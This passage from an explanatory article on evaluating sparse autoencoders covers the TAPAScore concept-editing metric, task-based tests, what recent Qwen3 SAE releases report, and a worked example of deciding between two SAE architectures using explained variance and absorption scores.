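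The second stage gives the TAPAScore, which is the average change for the added concept minus the average change for the removed one. Suppose the edit replaces a solid breast pattern with a spotted one. If the latents for "spotted" fire on 10% of the original images and 60% of the edited ones, they contribute 0.5. If the latents for "solid" drop from 70% to 30%, they contribute another 0.4, for a score of 0.9.

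Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from the matching score, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. On the bird images, the matching score for TopK SAEs on CLIP kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the TAPAScore of three of the four architectures also declined in the largest dictionaries, while the matching score did not. Across SAEs, the two scores correlated positively for birds but hardly at all, or negatively, for everyday scenes.

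So a wider dictionary can appear to match human concepts better while responding less reliably when those concepts change. This may be because its latents are more specific, and respond to a combination such as a particular species with a particular pattern. The matching stage can combine these latents for ordinary images, but an edited bird may have a combination that none of them covers.

The TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, which makes it more trustworthy than several older metrics that hardly changed under these conditions. One measure of how well a code preserves the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones.

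Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not carry over to language models, where dictionaries often have 16,000 latents or more. The method also works only for concepts that people have labelled, and poor labels lead to poor matches in the first stage. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same labels. The image model's output therefore contained the information, but a few SAE latents could express only part of it.

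For language models, the equivalent would be pairs of texts that differ in one property. These would be easy to make for some concepts, such as verb tense, and hard for others, such as sarcasm, where changing the tone usually changes the content too.

### The final task

All of these measurements are still substitutes for the intended use. If that use is known, the most direct test is to do the task with each SAE and with the best available method that doesn't need one.

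However, the result may hold only for that task. In AxBench, the latents that detected concepts best were no better for steering, so a team could easily improve its SAEs for detection without improving them for steering. Developers also can't tell from a poor result what went wrong. The SAE may have absorbed the concept, lost it in reconstruction or split it among many latents, and each problem needs a different fix. Developers therefore need diagnostic tests as well, even if they have a clear task.

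Choosing among many dictionary variants by their scores on one task also risks a new Goodhart effect, so a team should hold out some tasks until it has chosen.

### What recent releases report

Public releases of SAEs don't necessarily include such tests. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They follow the evaluation methods of Gemma Scope and report the damage to the model's predictions, explained variance, and a case study in which latents steer the model towards refusing requests. None of these measures whether people can interpret the latents, although the title calls the features interpretable. The researchers chose the JumpReLU architecture partly because earlier work had found that it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

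The results from He and colleagues show why more tests would help. On the outputs of attention layers, SAEs with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than SAEs with 16,000 did at the same L0. They suggest that splitting and absorption may be responsible, which is plausible, but an absorption score would help test it. The two fidelity measures also support different choices of L0, since doubling it from 80 to 160 made little difference to explained variance but generally reduced the damage to predictions.

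A release has a different purpose from a paper that proposes an architecture. Its users mainly need to know that the SAEs have trained properly, which fidelity measures are good for checking. But they will usually want to interpret the dictionary too, and a few more scores at one layer would help them choose between widths. He et al. place their work among large releases such as Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, but one paper is little evidence about what the others report.

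Papers on SAE methods often report many more metrics. Ghosh and colleagues ran all eight SAEBench metrics on Gemma 2 2B but only six on Qwen3-8B, because the suite supports RAVEL and unlearning only for Gemma models. Their results include SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using.

### Deciding whether to adopt a new SAE

Suppose a team has an SAE with an explained variance of 0.76 and an absorption score of 0.20. An SAE with a new architecture, but the same width and the same L0 of 80, has an explained variance of 0.79 and an absorption score of 0.32. The new SAE reconstructs the activations with about 12% less squared error but has more absorption.

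The team should first check that the comparison is fair, since dead latents or a shorter training run could account for the old SAE's lower absorption. It should also compare the two architectures at other L0 values, in case the difference in absorption appears only at an L0 of 80.

Comparing architectures on absorption then requires knowing how noisy the score is, which Chanin's audit didn't cover. With three training runs of each architecture, a difference has to be at least about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. If the standard deviation were 0.03, the threshold would be 0.07, and the difference of 0.12 would be significant.

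The team should next check whether the new SAE also does less damage to the model's predictions. If it does, it has captured something the model uses. If it doesn't, the extra explained variance is probably unimportant. The team should also count the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and train the new architecture on artificial data with known features, a test that matching pursuit SAEs would have failed.

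The absorption score also needs checking, since it covers only first letters. The team could choose a general concept that matters to it, such as computer code, and measure how often the main latent fires on each subtype. For example, the old SAE's code latent might fire on 90% of texts in every programming language, while the new SAE's fires on 95% of Java and C texts but only 55% of Python texts. An average could hide the drop on Python, so the team should look at the worst subtype.

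It should then test whether a small set of latents can recover the missing cases, using labelled examples and a search like the one Klotz and colleagues use. If adding a latent for Python brings detection back to 95%, absorption is manageable for concepts with labelled examples. If the missing cases are scattered over dozens of latents, the new SAE is a poor choice for tasks that require finding every case.

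The answer now depends on the use. For monitoring, the team should compare both SAEs with a linear probe at the same false alarm rate. If the probe finds more cases than either SAE, as it has in most published comparisons, the team should use the probe instead. For suggesting hypotheses about a dataset, the team can run the same search with both SAEs and count how many suggestions hold up on new data. For tracing how the model reaches its answers, the SAE that damages predictions less has an advantage, but the team should also check that the most dominant latents are still interpretable.

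Several popular measurements wouldn't help with this decision. Automated interpretability scores barely change with absorption, and SCR and TPP are too unreliable. Description length, when computed with a separate code for each latent, would tend to give the new SAE a better score because of its absorption.

If the team plans to publish an SAE for people whose tasks it can't predict, the old one is the safer default. Three points of explained variance are weak evidence of better latents, while absorption leaves latents with exceptions that users can't know about. It would also be worth training the new architecture with nested dictionaries, as in a Matryoshka SAE, to see whether it keeps most of its reconstruction gain without the extra absorption.
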